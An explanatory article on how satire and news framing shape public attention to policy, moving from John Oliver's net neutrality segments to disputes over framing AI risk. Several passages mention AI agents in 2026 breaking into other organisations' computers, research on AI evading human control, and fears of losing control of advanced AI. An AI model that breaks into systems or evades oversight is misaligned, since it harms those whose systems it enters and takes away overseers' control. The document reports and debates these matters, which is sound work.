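# How satire and mass media framing affect public attention to AI and its regulation

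## From a broadcast to a rule: the steps and how they are measured

Research on media influence examines how news, comedy, film and drama affect what the public pays attention to, what people think and what governments do. In the best-known recent case, John Oliver, host of the HBO satire programme *Last Week Tonight*, urged viewers in 2014 and again in 2017 to comment on US rules for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), as journalists, comedians and film-makers show the public very different dangers, and legislators and regulators choose which to act on. These dangers include present harms, such as sexual deepfakes, harmful chatbot conversations, discrimination and job loss, and extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

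A claim that a programme changed policy usually assumes five steps: people see the programme, they pay more attention to the issue, they form or change an opinion about it, some of them act by writing to an agency, calling a legislator or voting, and officials respond. Any of these steps can fail. Millions of viewers may laugh at a segment and soon forget the subject, or come to care about it without agreeing on a remedy. People with firm opinions may never act on them, and officials may read every letter without changing policy.

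The order of the steps can also vary. A minister may watch the programme and act before the public notices the issue, and a viewer who already held the opinion may have needed only the address of the comment page to submit a comment. Producers also tend to pick subjects that governments are already deciding on, so a rule that follows a broadcast might have been made without it.

For these reasons the more careful studies test the steps separately. *Agenda-Setting With Satire* (Boukes, 2019) did this for two episodes of the Dutch satire show *Zondag met Lubach* about TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Boukes used a two-wave panel survey to measure what viewers learned, and a randomised experiment to test whether watching made people feel they understood TTIP and so give it more importance. He then tracked attention among the public, the media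 and politicians over time. Such an experiment can show cause, but only among people told to watch, while data over time cover a whole country but rarely show who watched.

### Attention and framing

Salience is how much attention and importance people give an issue, as distinct from what they think should be done about it. Agenda setting is the process by which media prominence makes an issue seem more important to the public or to officials. An agenda is the set of issues a group is attending to at a given time, and researchers distinguish the public agenda (citizens), the media agenda (news outlets) and the policy agenda (government bodies). The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails at telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

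Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what issues most concerned them, and compared the answers with what the news media serving the town had emphasised. The two matched closely, but the match cannot show which influenced the other, since editors also follow their readers. Later work with data over time helps answer that question. Boukes, Aalbers and Andersen (2022), in *Political fact or political fiction?*, tracked Danish newspaper coverage and Google searches week by week for the topics of 30 television episodes. Coverage predicted searches in 12 of the 30 cases, and searches predicted coverage in one.

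In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular definition of a problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated certain civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

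Entman also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the option with a guaranteed outcome as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When they described the same option as letting 400 die, 22% did. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to it.

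Attention and framing can change independently. A newspaper might print ten articles on AI every month. In January they are about teenagers and chatbots, and they present the problem as harm to children, the cause as careless product design and the remedy as age checks or legal liability. In June they are about researchers who fear losing control of advanced systems, and they present the problem as human extinction, the cause as a race between companies and the remedy as a pause or a treaty. The frame has changed, but the amount of coverage has not. A scandal could instead raise coverage to forty articles a month, all about teenagers and chatbots and all using the January frame.

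Polls that track attention would not register the first kind of change. In every month from January to July 2026, 1% of Americans or fewer named the advancement of computers and technology as the country's most important problem (Gallup, 2026). That category would include both someone worried about chatbots and someone worried about extinction.

Framing and agenda-setting overlap. Entman used "salience" for details within a story, whereas agenda-setting researchers first used it for whole issues. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field later expanded to include the attributes of issues, which moved it closer to the study of framing.

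### What news, satire and fiction claim to be true

A journalist vouches for every statement in a news report and is expected to correct any that are false. A satirist mixes sincere claims with exaggeration, impersonation and invented scenes, and trusts the audience to tell them apart. A dramatist claims at most that events roughly like those shown could happen.

Audiences and critics do not always keep news, satire and fiction apart. The Television Critics Association chose *The Daily Show*, a nightly satire that billed itself as fake news, as the outstanding news and information programme of 2004, ahead of nominees such as *60 Minutes* and *Frontline*. Notre Dame Magazine reported that its host, Jon Stewart, acted mystified. Fiction can also resemble news. The Danish drama *Borgen*, about a fictional prime minister, had a full-time researcher on its writing team to get the politics right,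 and Boukes and colleagues cite research in which viewers took fiction to be a partly accurate picture of the world.

AI adds another difficulty because much of the argument concerns events that have not happened. A reporter covering extinction risk can confirm that a researcher gave a certain probability, but not that the probability is right.

### Measuring attention

The oldest of the three usual measures is an open-ended poll question. Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The method's great strength is that interviewers offer no list of answers, so the replies are unprompted. Staff sort them into categories afterwards. People may name several problems, so the July 2026 figures add up to 133%. The method also works across countries. In 2025 Gallup put a similar question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries, and Axios'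 *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reported that politics came first in the United States and in only eight other countries.

The question picks up sudden events quickly. Gallup found that mentions of immigration fell from 19% in December 2025 to 10% in January, rose to 20% in February, and fell to 8% by May. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 1% in February to 5% in March, after the United States and Israel struck Iran. The question is much worse at picking up issues that people care about but would not put first. In July, 4% named healthcare and 3% named war in the Middle East. Yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in October that healthcare and the Iran war were, along with the economy, voters' top priorities. The two results cover different groups, all adults and voters, and are three months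 apart, but the difference in wording probably accounts for much of the gap.

The survey's categories can also hide concern about AI. The answer of a worker who fears that AI will take her job may well be counted under unemployment, and that of a man who thinks Congress is failing to control AI may be counted under poor leadership. The July sample was about 1,200 people, so one percentage point represents twelve respondents. A comedy segment could double the number of people worried about an issue that few people worry about without visibly changing the results.

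The second measure is Google search volume, which is cheap, runs continuously and cannot be influenced by an interviewer. Boukes and colleagues took the weekly figures for the half year before and after each *Borgen* episode. They cite earlier work in which search volume closely tracked survey results, but they also acknowledge its weaknesses. Google publishes only relative figures, with the busiest week set at 100, so a researcher cannot tell whether a peak stands for five hundred people or fifty thousand. It publishes nothing for topics with too few searches and does not disclose the cut-off. The phrase "government fraud" returned no data, and the team had to replace "Russian espionage" with "espionage". The figures also do not separate viewers' searches from everyone else's.

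More basically, searches are only an indirect measure of salience, or how much a subject is on people's minds. Someone can worry about a subject for years without looking it up. The opposite problem is probably worse for AI, since many people who type "AI" into a search box simply want to use a chatbot.

The third approach is to count newspaper stories to follow the media agenda, and parliamentary questions, hearings or bills to follow the policy agenda. For the *Borgen* study, researchers counted weekly items in five national newspapers. A plain count gives a front-page lead the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, although McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, lists position, headline size and length among the cues audiences use to judge how much a topic matters. Some writers also use story counts as a proxy for public concern, which assumes the agenda-setting effect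 they should be testing. Parliamentary questions are an imperfect measure too, because a member can ask one to please constituents or get into the papers, and the answer need not lead to any action.

### Notice and comment

In the United States, citizens often act, and officials respond, through a procedure called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone and must answer the significant ones. The requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains the stages.

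Before an agency can write a rule, Congress must give it authority over the subject. Sometimes a statute orders the agency to write the rule, but more often officials survey their field and decide which problems to address first. Accidents, new technology, petitions, lawsuits and presidential directives can all prompt them to act. A broadcast could also matter a good deal to that decision, but its influence would be very hard to prove because officials don't have to record that a television programme gave them the idea.

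The agency then drafts its proposal. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft, and the agency must estimate costs and benefits. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons, main data, legal authority and usually the full text. It collects public comments in a docket, the official file for that proceeding. The comment period generally lasts 30 to 60 days, though a complex rule may get 180 or more. Agencies generally have no legal duty to consider late comments, so those prompted by a broadcast after the deadline may be ignored. A broadcast, campaign or event during the comment period can cause a sudden rise in comments, called a comment surge.

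After the deadline, staff review the whole record, including the comments, scientific data and expert opinion. They may drop the proposal, adjust it, publish a new version if the changes are substantial, or go ahead. The White House office reviews significant rules a second time. In the final rule, the agency must give its reasons, respond to the major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for major rules. Congress can still cancel it with a resolution that the president signs, and anyone who believes the agency violated the required procedure can go to court.

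The Office of the Federal Register says the notice-and-comment process "is not like a ballot initiative". An agency may not choose a side because that side received more comments. It has to show from the record that its rule serves the purposes for which Congress gave it power. A count of comments cannot show that, especially since the people who comment are not a representative sample of any group.

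*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, an agency must consider the comments it receives and respond to the significant ones. If one engineer shows that a proposed limit is physically impossible to meet, the agency has to address the point, and opponents can raise the failure in court if it doesn't. A hundred thousand copies of "I oppose this rule" add almost nothing legally, but they may still matter politically because the heads of agencies have to face Congress and the press.

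An agency that wants to repeal a rule must go through the same steps, so the Federal Communications Commission took comments on net neutrality both when it proposed rules in 2014 and when it proposed to repeal them in 2017.

Agencies can also skip the comment stage. The Act exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, on the agency's own management, and on grants and contracts, so an agency might not have to open a docket for a rule about how the government buys AI software. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that agencies can also skip the usual steps for "good cause", when those steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts have mostly treated this exception as an emergency measure.

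Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the second Trump administration has stretched all of these exceptions. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. Agencies often use an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. One study found that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim rules they had published since the early 1990s. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Federal Rulemaking* (August 2026) that agencies were still using good cause and other mechanisms to avoid public comment. Some judges have resisted, including a federal court in Washington that threw out much of a February 2026 rule on immigration appeals because the exceptions did not cover it. The government has appealed.

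### Routes that bypass the docket

Many decisions don't go through this procedure. Numbers matter in a legislature because its members face voters, so a thousand identical phone calls can worry a politician in a way that a thousand identical comments should not worry an agency. A president can sign an executive order without a comment period, although if the order tells an agency to write a rule, the agency may still have to take comments on it. A lawsuit needs only one plaintiff with a specific injury, so a family that sues a chatbot company can force it to hand over documents or change its product while the issue still ranks low in every national poll.

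Local permits are the least visible route. A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs approval from a county or town, whose board may hold its hearing in a room that forty residents can fill. Attention on that scale might show up in the planning board's minutes, but it will not show up in national polls and probably won't show up in a count of stories in the big newspapers.

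## Two views on whether satire and entertainment move policy

A television programme could in principle influence any of these decisions, from a federal rule to a county permit, but scholars disagree about how often this happens. Optimists argue that entertainment brings public affairs to people who would otherwise avoid them, and that officials behave differently when more people are paying attention. Sceptics argue that the effect is small or soon fades, and that comedians often get credit for what lobbyists, campaigners and elections did.

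### The optimists' case

Much of the optimism rests on a theory by the political scientist Matthew Baum. In *Sex, Lies, and War* (2002), he argued that people who pay little attention to politics still come across some of it as "an incidental byproduct of seeking entertainment", which is called incidental exposure. He developed the argument in a book, *Soft News Goes to War* (2003).

Baum argues that because people have limited time, they take in information only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the other things they could be doing. He thinks the benefit a typical person gets from political information has hardly changed in half a century. However, the time and effort needed to take in some of it have fallen sharply, because broadcasters learned to present wars and scandals as human drama, inside programmes that people were already watching. He calls these programmes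 soft news, which includes celebrity magazine shows, tabloid news shows and talk shows. A viewer who turns on *Entertainment Tonight* for the celebrities hears about a missile strike with almost no extra effort, even if she is no more interested in foreign policy than before.

The missile strike is Baum's example, from the book's opening chapter, *War and Entertainment*. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at suspected terrorist sites in Afghanistan and Sudan, three days after President Clinton testified about his alleged affair with Monica Lewinsky. *Entertainment Tonight*, *Access Hollywood* and *Extra* all led with the attack that evening. *Entertainment Tonight* usually reached about 6 million households, while each big network newscast reached between 6 and 8 million.

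Of the 46 soft news items that Baum found from the week after the strikes, 35 mentioned *Wag the Dog*, a film in which a president's fixer stages a fake war to distract the public from a sex scandal. Only 11 of the 69 stories on the network evening newscasts mentioned the film or Lewinsky. In polls, more than 75% of the public supported the strikes, but as many as 40% thought that distracting the country was at least one of the president's motives. Baum suggests that soft news led some viewers to make a connection they would otherwise have missed. He accepts that many people would have made it without prompting, and the polls cannot separate the two groups.

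Baum argues that soft news can influence policy by enlarging the audience for an issue, because officials worry more about failure when more people are watching. A president might therefore take fewer risks abroad. Politicians can also revive a half-forgotten story at election time. A voter who barely noticed the American withdrawal from Somalia may hold it against the president when an opponent brings it up.

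This applies to a fairly narrow range of stories, which Baum describes as those with scandal, violence, heroism or an obvious villain. Soft news programmes have traditionally ignored most other political issues. That makes it harder to credit entertainment with regulation, because the typical proposed rule has none of those things.

*Seize Your Moment, My Lovely Trolls* (Brewer, Young and colleagues, 2018) makes a separate argument about dull subjects. It proposes that satirists can provide the public with a kind of information subsidy when an issue is complicated and few people know about it. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced the term in 1980 for the way government offices, public relations firms and interest groups supply the media with ready-made information to influence what gets covered and how. A press release, for example, saves the reporter work and gives the sender's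 version of events.

Net neutrality was such an issue. The evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC together ran four stories on it in 2014 and 2015, and fewer than half of Americans in a November 2014 poll had heard the term. In his segment of 1 June 2014, John Oliver joked that the only two words promising more boredom were "featuring Sting". He also argued that the boredom helped the cable companies, because anyone who wants to do something evil should put it "inside something boring". If he is right, explaining a rule clearly takes an advantage away from the companies that gain from it.

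Oliver described the proposal as a fast lane for companies that could pay and a slow lane for everyone else. He then showed the address of the comment page and asked internet commenters to "focus your indiscriminate rage in a useful direction". Stephen Colbert had used a different technique in January of that year on *The Colbert Report*, where he played a blustering conservative host. As he began to denounce the cable companies, the picture froze and a buffering symbol appeared. When the programme resumed, he announced that he loved his cable company.

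Brewer and colleagues suggest that some of Oliver's viewers had already learned facts about net neutrality from the news, and that the segment's analogies and instructions helped them turn those facts into an opinion. An earlier study of Colbert, who had joked at length about *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on campaign spending, provided a precedent. His viewers' opinions of the decision changed in a distinctive way after they saw ordinary news coverage that mentioned him.

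Campaigners can also use clips of satire after the broadcast. Geoffrey Baym and Chirag Shah showed in 2011 how advocacy groups and ordinary citizens used clips from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* to persuade and mobilise others. The clips spread through large edited websites, small campaign sites and individuals with hardly any money. Groups that could never afford to produce a professional video get one for free, and the segment reaches people who never watch the programme. Brewer and colleagues add that online campaigns are often scattered, and a satirist with a large audience can give them a single focus.

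Optimists also argue that satire reaches people who do not follow political news in traditional media. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Voting behaviour is influenced by ‘Zondag met Lubach’*, Mark Boukes found that political satire on television attracts such viewers. He hoped that *Zondag met Lubach* would return to the air a few weeks before a Dutch election, so that young people could prepare to vote.

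The most recent statement of the optimists' case is modest. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Carter (2026), in *Trump Tried to Silence Late Night*, wrote that it was "probably too much" to give late-night comedians a major part in the result, which he attributed to anger about prices, war and corruption. But he thought the monologues "may well have helped keep those issues and outrages front of mind", and pointed out that Jimmy Kimmel's election-night monologue had drawn 14 million views on YouTube. Those views came after people had voted, so they indicate the size of Kimmel's audience but not whether he influenced its votes.

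### The sceptics' case

Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, doubts that the people optimists hope to reach are still watching. His *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) begins with American television in the 1960s and 1970s, when viewers had few channels and the networks all scheduled news around dinner time. People first decided to watch television and then picked the least objectionable programme. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% of respondents said they watched programmes because they came on the channel that was already on, or because someone else wanted to see them. The three network newscasts had a combined market share of almost 90%. Prior thinks many of those viewers had never been very interested in politics and had nothing else to watch.

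Cable television and the internet let people who liked news have it all day and people who preferred entertainment avoid it altogether. To test this, Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and interviewed most of them again a year later. He asked them to pick their four favourite types of programme from a list of ten and to mark any they really disliked. Only 5% put news first and 3% disliked it. Half neither disliked it nor put it in their top four.

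Among people with neither cable nor home internet, liking news made little difference to political knowledge. Among people with both, Prior estimated that those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who liked it least, compared with a gap of about 9% between the most and the least educated. Having cable and internet also raised the estimated chance of voting from about 65% to 82% among people who ranked news in their top three, and lowered it from about 69% to 64% among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it. Prior interviewed the same people twice, which helped him rule out the possibility that well-informed people had simply bought cable first. When he repeated the analysis on older surveys, cable again widened the knowledge gap but internet access did not.

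On this argument, a satire programme faces a harder task than the old evening news did, because its viewers have many alternatives and someone who finds politics tedious can choose a comedy with no politics in it. Prior (2007) wrote in a newspaper article, *So much news, so few fans*, that the danger for entertainment fans was not that partisan commentators would seduce them but "that they don't know who such people are". Not all scholars accept that choice has this effect. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, a study of 18 democracies from 1995 to 2015, call the claim "often-stated, but disputed".

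Even when a broadcast does reach people, they may soon lose interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems in the United States goes through an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when people start to care.
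2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened, and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a lot of money and would require sacrifices from those who benefit from the way things are. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but they also let millions of people get around.
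4. Interest gradually declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid a subject that feels threatening, and the rest get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its own stage of alarm.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

A satirist can help a great deal with the second stage but can do very little about the third. Timing also matters, because public alarm might last through a comment period, but the agency makes its decision months later. A new administration can reopen the question years after that.

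Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if only a minority suffered from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its cause, and the subject was not exciting in itself, or no longer was. Some present harms from AI fit this description well. Sexual deepfakes, for example, hurt a small share of people, while many more enjoy or profit from the same image tools. Extinction risk fits less neatly. Nobody is suffering from it yet, so there may be little new to report between warnings.

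The cycle only partly supports the sceptics, because Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes governments create while attention is high almost always survive. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty and still running when he wrote, although poverty had faded as a public concern. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) adds some support, finding that organisational activity in government peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern.

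In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential explanation of why some bursts of attention lead to a new agency or law and others do not. Drawing on interviews with people in and around the US government, he described three mostly independent streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have been working on, and politics, including elections, changes of administration and the national mood. Policy changes when the three come together in what he called a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that this requires close attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with both the motive and the chance to adopt it. Many windows open, but most close without a change in policy. Because attention "often lurches to another problem" before anyone can work out a response, advocates may need to have their solution ready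 beforehand.

A television segment can draw attention to an issue, but it can't easily supply a drafted rule or an official willing to act. When Oliver's segment aired in 2014, the Federal Communications Commission had already made a proposal and was asking for comments, so much of the policy work was done. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates attention from adoption in its title, and defines success as a government selecting one of several competing ideas and formally adopting it.

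Kingdon also doubted the influence of the press. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) quotes a passage in which he wrote that examples of media importance were "fairly rare" and that journalists mostly report what the government is already doing. The paper also cites a 1977 study by Jack Walker, who looked at three safety laws in the US Senate and concluded that the *New York Times* had followed the legislative process rather than led it. Both findings concern news, but satirists generally take their subjects from the news. Oliver opened the 2014 segment by telling viewers they might have heard worrying references to the internet on the news lately.

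Finally, sceptics argue that organised interests and party control decide the outcome. Internet providers have money, lobbyists and a central organisation, and they ran advertisements against net neutrality rules. On the other side, President Obama publicly called for strong rules in November 2014, and the Commission approved them the following February. A chairman appointed by President Trump later had them repealed, despite Oliver's second appeal to his viewers. Yoh (2018) observes in an undergraduate thesis, *Democracy At Stake in the Digital Age*, that enforcement of net neutrality "changes with every turnover of administration".

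Yoh also describes an earlier dispute in which campaigners got results six years before Oliver's first segment. In 2007, tests by the Associated Press and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed that the cable company Comcast was interfering with file-sharing traffic. Advocacy groups filed complaints, took part in hearings and gathered more than 200,000 complaints and comments, and the Commission ordered Comcast to stop. The case suggests that organised groups can generate a large public response without a comedian's help. It fits less well with the claim about party control, since Republicans ran the Commission at the time.

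### Where they agree, and the questions that divide them

Baum and Prior agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think that most people who ignore politics do so because it doesn't interest them, and neither expects entertainment to change that. Prior also accepts that people learn from things they never meant to watch. He wrote that political advertising might be the best hope for an evenly informed electorate, because it interrupts the programmes that entertainment fans enjoy.

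Baum's and Prior's findings can both be true. Baum found that soft news narrowed the gap in attention to a few dramatic issues. Prior found that choice widened the gap in general political knowledge, which he measured with questions such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. A person can hear about a missile strike on a talk show and still not know which party controls the House. Neither side offers decisive evidence that entertainment affects policy, and Baum calls his own evidence on long-term trends circumstantial.

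To bring a new public into a technical policy debate, a comedian has to reach uninterested people and make a dull rule understandable at the same time. The optimists' theories explain these separately. Baum's theory explains how entertainment reaches uninterested people, but mostly with dramatic stories. The idea of satire as an information subsidy explains how a dull rule becomes understandable, but the people who benefit may be those who were already following the subject.

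The two sides disagree on five questions, the most basic being whether attention rises at all, and among whom. A jump in searches after a broadcast would support the optimists, but if it came entirely from regular news readers, Prior would be right about the audience. A useful test would therefore compare people who follow the news with people who do not.

The *Wag the Dog* coverage gave viewers a reason both to pay attention to a military strike and to suspect the president. Baum reports that politically inattentive people who consumed soft news were more sceptical of American foreign policy than similar people who did not. Satire could plausibly lower trust in regulators and companies in the same way. This might discourage people from taking part, since writing to an agency they believe is corrupt would seem pointless, or it might make them angry enough to write.

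Another question is whether people act after a broadcast, and whether they would have acted without it. If an advocacy group emails its members the morning after, their comments will look exactly like those from viewers. Researchers therefore cannot use a large number of comments as proof that the broadcast prompted people to act unless they can work out who sent them and why.

Establishing whether officials respond is even harder. The useful cases are those where different officials faced the same pressure, or where an agency changed a specific provision and cited a commenter's argument as its reason.

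Finally, a survey taken the week after a programme cannot show whether viewers' concern will last. But a segment could have a lasting effect even if viewers forgot it within a month, provided an agency or legislature acted before they forgot and nobody later undid the decision.

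## Competing complaints about how the media frame AI risk

Few people were paying attention to net neutrality when John Oliver took it up, but news outlets already cover AI heavily, and people disagree about which dangers they should show. Some critics complain that stories about human extinction distract from present harms and make AI companies look more powerful than they are. Some safety researchers complain that the public hears about lost jobs and harmful chatbots but too little about losing control of AI altogether. Other writers think these dangers share causes and remedies, so attention to one kind can help with the other.

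### Five frames and the remedies they suggest

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and on 57 interviews with AI professionals. It found disputes over how developers create AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. It also cites Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and effective accelerationism, which favours building AI as fast as possible.

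Sorting the coverage by remedy gives a slightly different list:

| Frame | The problem | Its cause | The remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | People miss out on growth and better services | Heavy regulation and public fear | Investment and light rules |
| Runaway technology | People lose control of advanced AI | Developers move faster than safety work | A slowdown, a pause or a treaty |
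| Corporate accountability | Companies harm people and pass on the costs | Concentrated power and weak oversight | Liability, permits and disclosure |
| Economic threat | Workers lose jobs and income | Employers replace people with AI | Basic income, or limits on replacement |
| Race with China | A rival country takes the lead | Restrictions at home | Faster building and fewer restrictions |

Framing can affect what people support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2021 American survey in which people were more supportive of related policies when AI was presented as technological progress and less supportive when it was presented as a risk.

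The mix of frames also varies by country. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared 12,924 news stories from North America, the Middle East, China and India, and found that cautionary stories were prominent in the North American press. It warns against treating those stories as a global consensus. The same caution applies to the complaints below, since nearly all of them come from American writers arguing about American coverage.

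People who frame the same event differently can want different things done about it. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Reporters who use the runaway-technology frame ask how the systems escaped control. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" in a WIRED interview excerpted on Mastodon by Moskovitz (2026). She said that when a bridge falls, people want to know who built it so badly, and that builders need permits.

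The way a risk is framed does not always determine what should be done about it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the extinction coverage of September 2026, told Fox News that "we have no other choice but to cooperate internationally", in an interview quoted by The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to his message. Only governments can sign a treaty, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to tell the public what to do.

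People who agree that AI threatens jobs can also disagree sharply about how to respond. US congressman Greg Casar, quoted in ScheerPost's *We know that they are trying to get rid of a huge…* (2026), said Silicon Valley planned to hand out a small basic income to make high unemployment more tolerable. He called unemployment of 10% or 20% for the sake of a few rich men "completely dystopic" and said it was not inevitable.

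Rivalry with China can serve as an argument for speed or for restraint in AI development. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, predicted that the White House would answer every question about jobs, water or children with "But what about China?" Coxon saw the rivalry as a reason for restraint and told Fox that President Trump should make a deal with Beijing.

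### The complaint that extinction stories distract

This complaint predates the 2026 coverage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and all four objected.

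According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the experts agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

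Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made the moral case more fully in an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. AI systems already harm low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argued that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the harm to everyone else didn't matter. Her argument would hold even if the extinction risk were real.

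Critics writing in September 2026 also argued that some people benefit from doomsday talk about AI. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, wrote that it helps companies exaggerate what their software can do, eases the way for protectionist laws and helps distance executives from their decisions. He thinks media owners benefit too, because the story brings in clicks without challenging anyone rich. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, he explained the story's appeal by saying that AI's real problems, such as exhaust fumes from data centres, "mostly make for a shitty movie".

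Bode weakens his case by overstating Coxon's concern. He describes it as a claim that software has already become sentient, but Coxon warned on Fox about what self-improving systems could do by the end of the decade. Bode also dismisses Coxon as someone who had spent four months at Anthropic. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dislikes the coverage nearly as much, but points out that Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI for more than two years.

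Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but objects to the results. He writes that whenever they warn that AI will kill everyone, investors put in billions more, and that a decade of warnings has left the leading companies richer and more powerful.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour also accepts that the insiders are sincere. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Saying that a machine could destroy humanity makes it sound worth an enormous investment. Conscientious developers can even use the risk as a reason to continue, by saying that worse people will build the machine if they stop.

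Other critics connect the warnings to regulation. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports Gebru's view that the companies are lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing law. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, because executives began calling for a slowdown just as bipartisan opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She also acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the scare, which counts against the idea that fear helps sell the product.

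The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), arguing that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. This is good evidence against a plot, but it doesn't answer Marcus or Lennard, who say that talking about the danger helps the companies regardless of intent.

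Industry spending also complicates the claim that talk of extinction benefits the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call the safety movement "doomers" and accuse it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. A large part of the industry is therefore paying to stop such talk. Critics could answer that the talk helps one company against the others, but that is a much narrower claim.

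### The complaint that familiar harms hide a worse one

Jeffrey Ladish left his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and started Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a couple of years later he decided that there was plenty of research and that the field needed people to explain it to everyone else. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI, described "this massive awareness gap with the public". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

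The case for giving this risk priority is based on its size. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. With more than 8 billion people alive, that comes to over 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to chatbots. Extinction would also have to be prevented in advance, whereas a legislature can still pass a law after the first deepfake scandal. The case depends on the probability of extinction, though, and someone who agrees with Marcus would put that close to zero.

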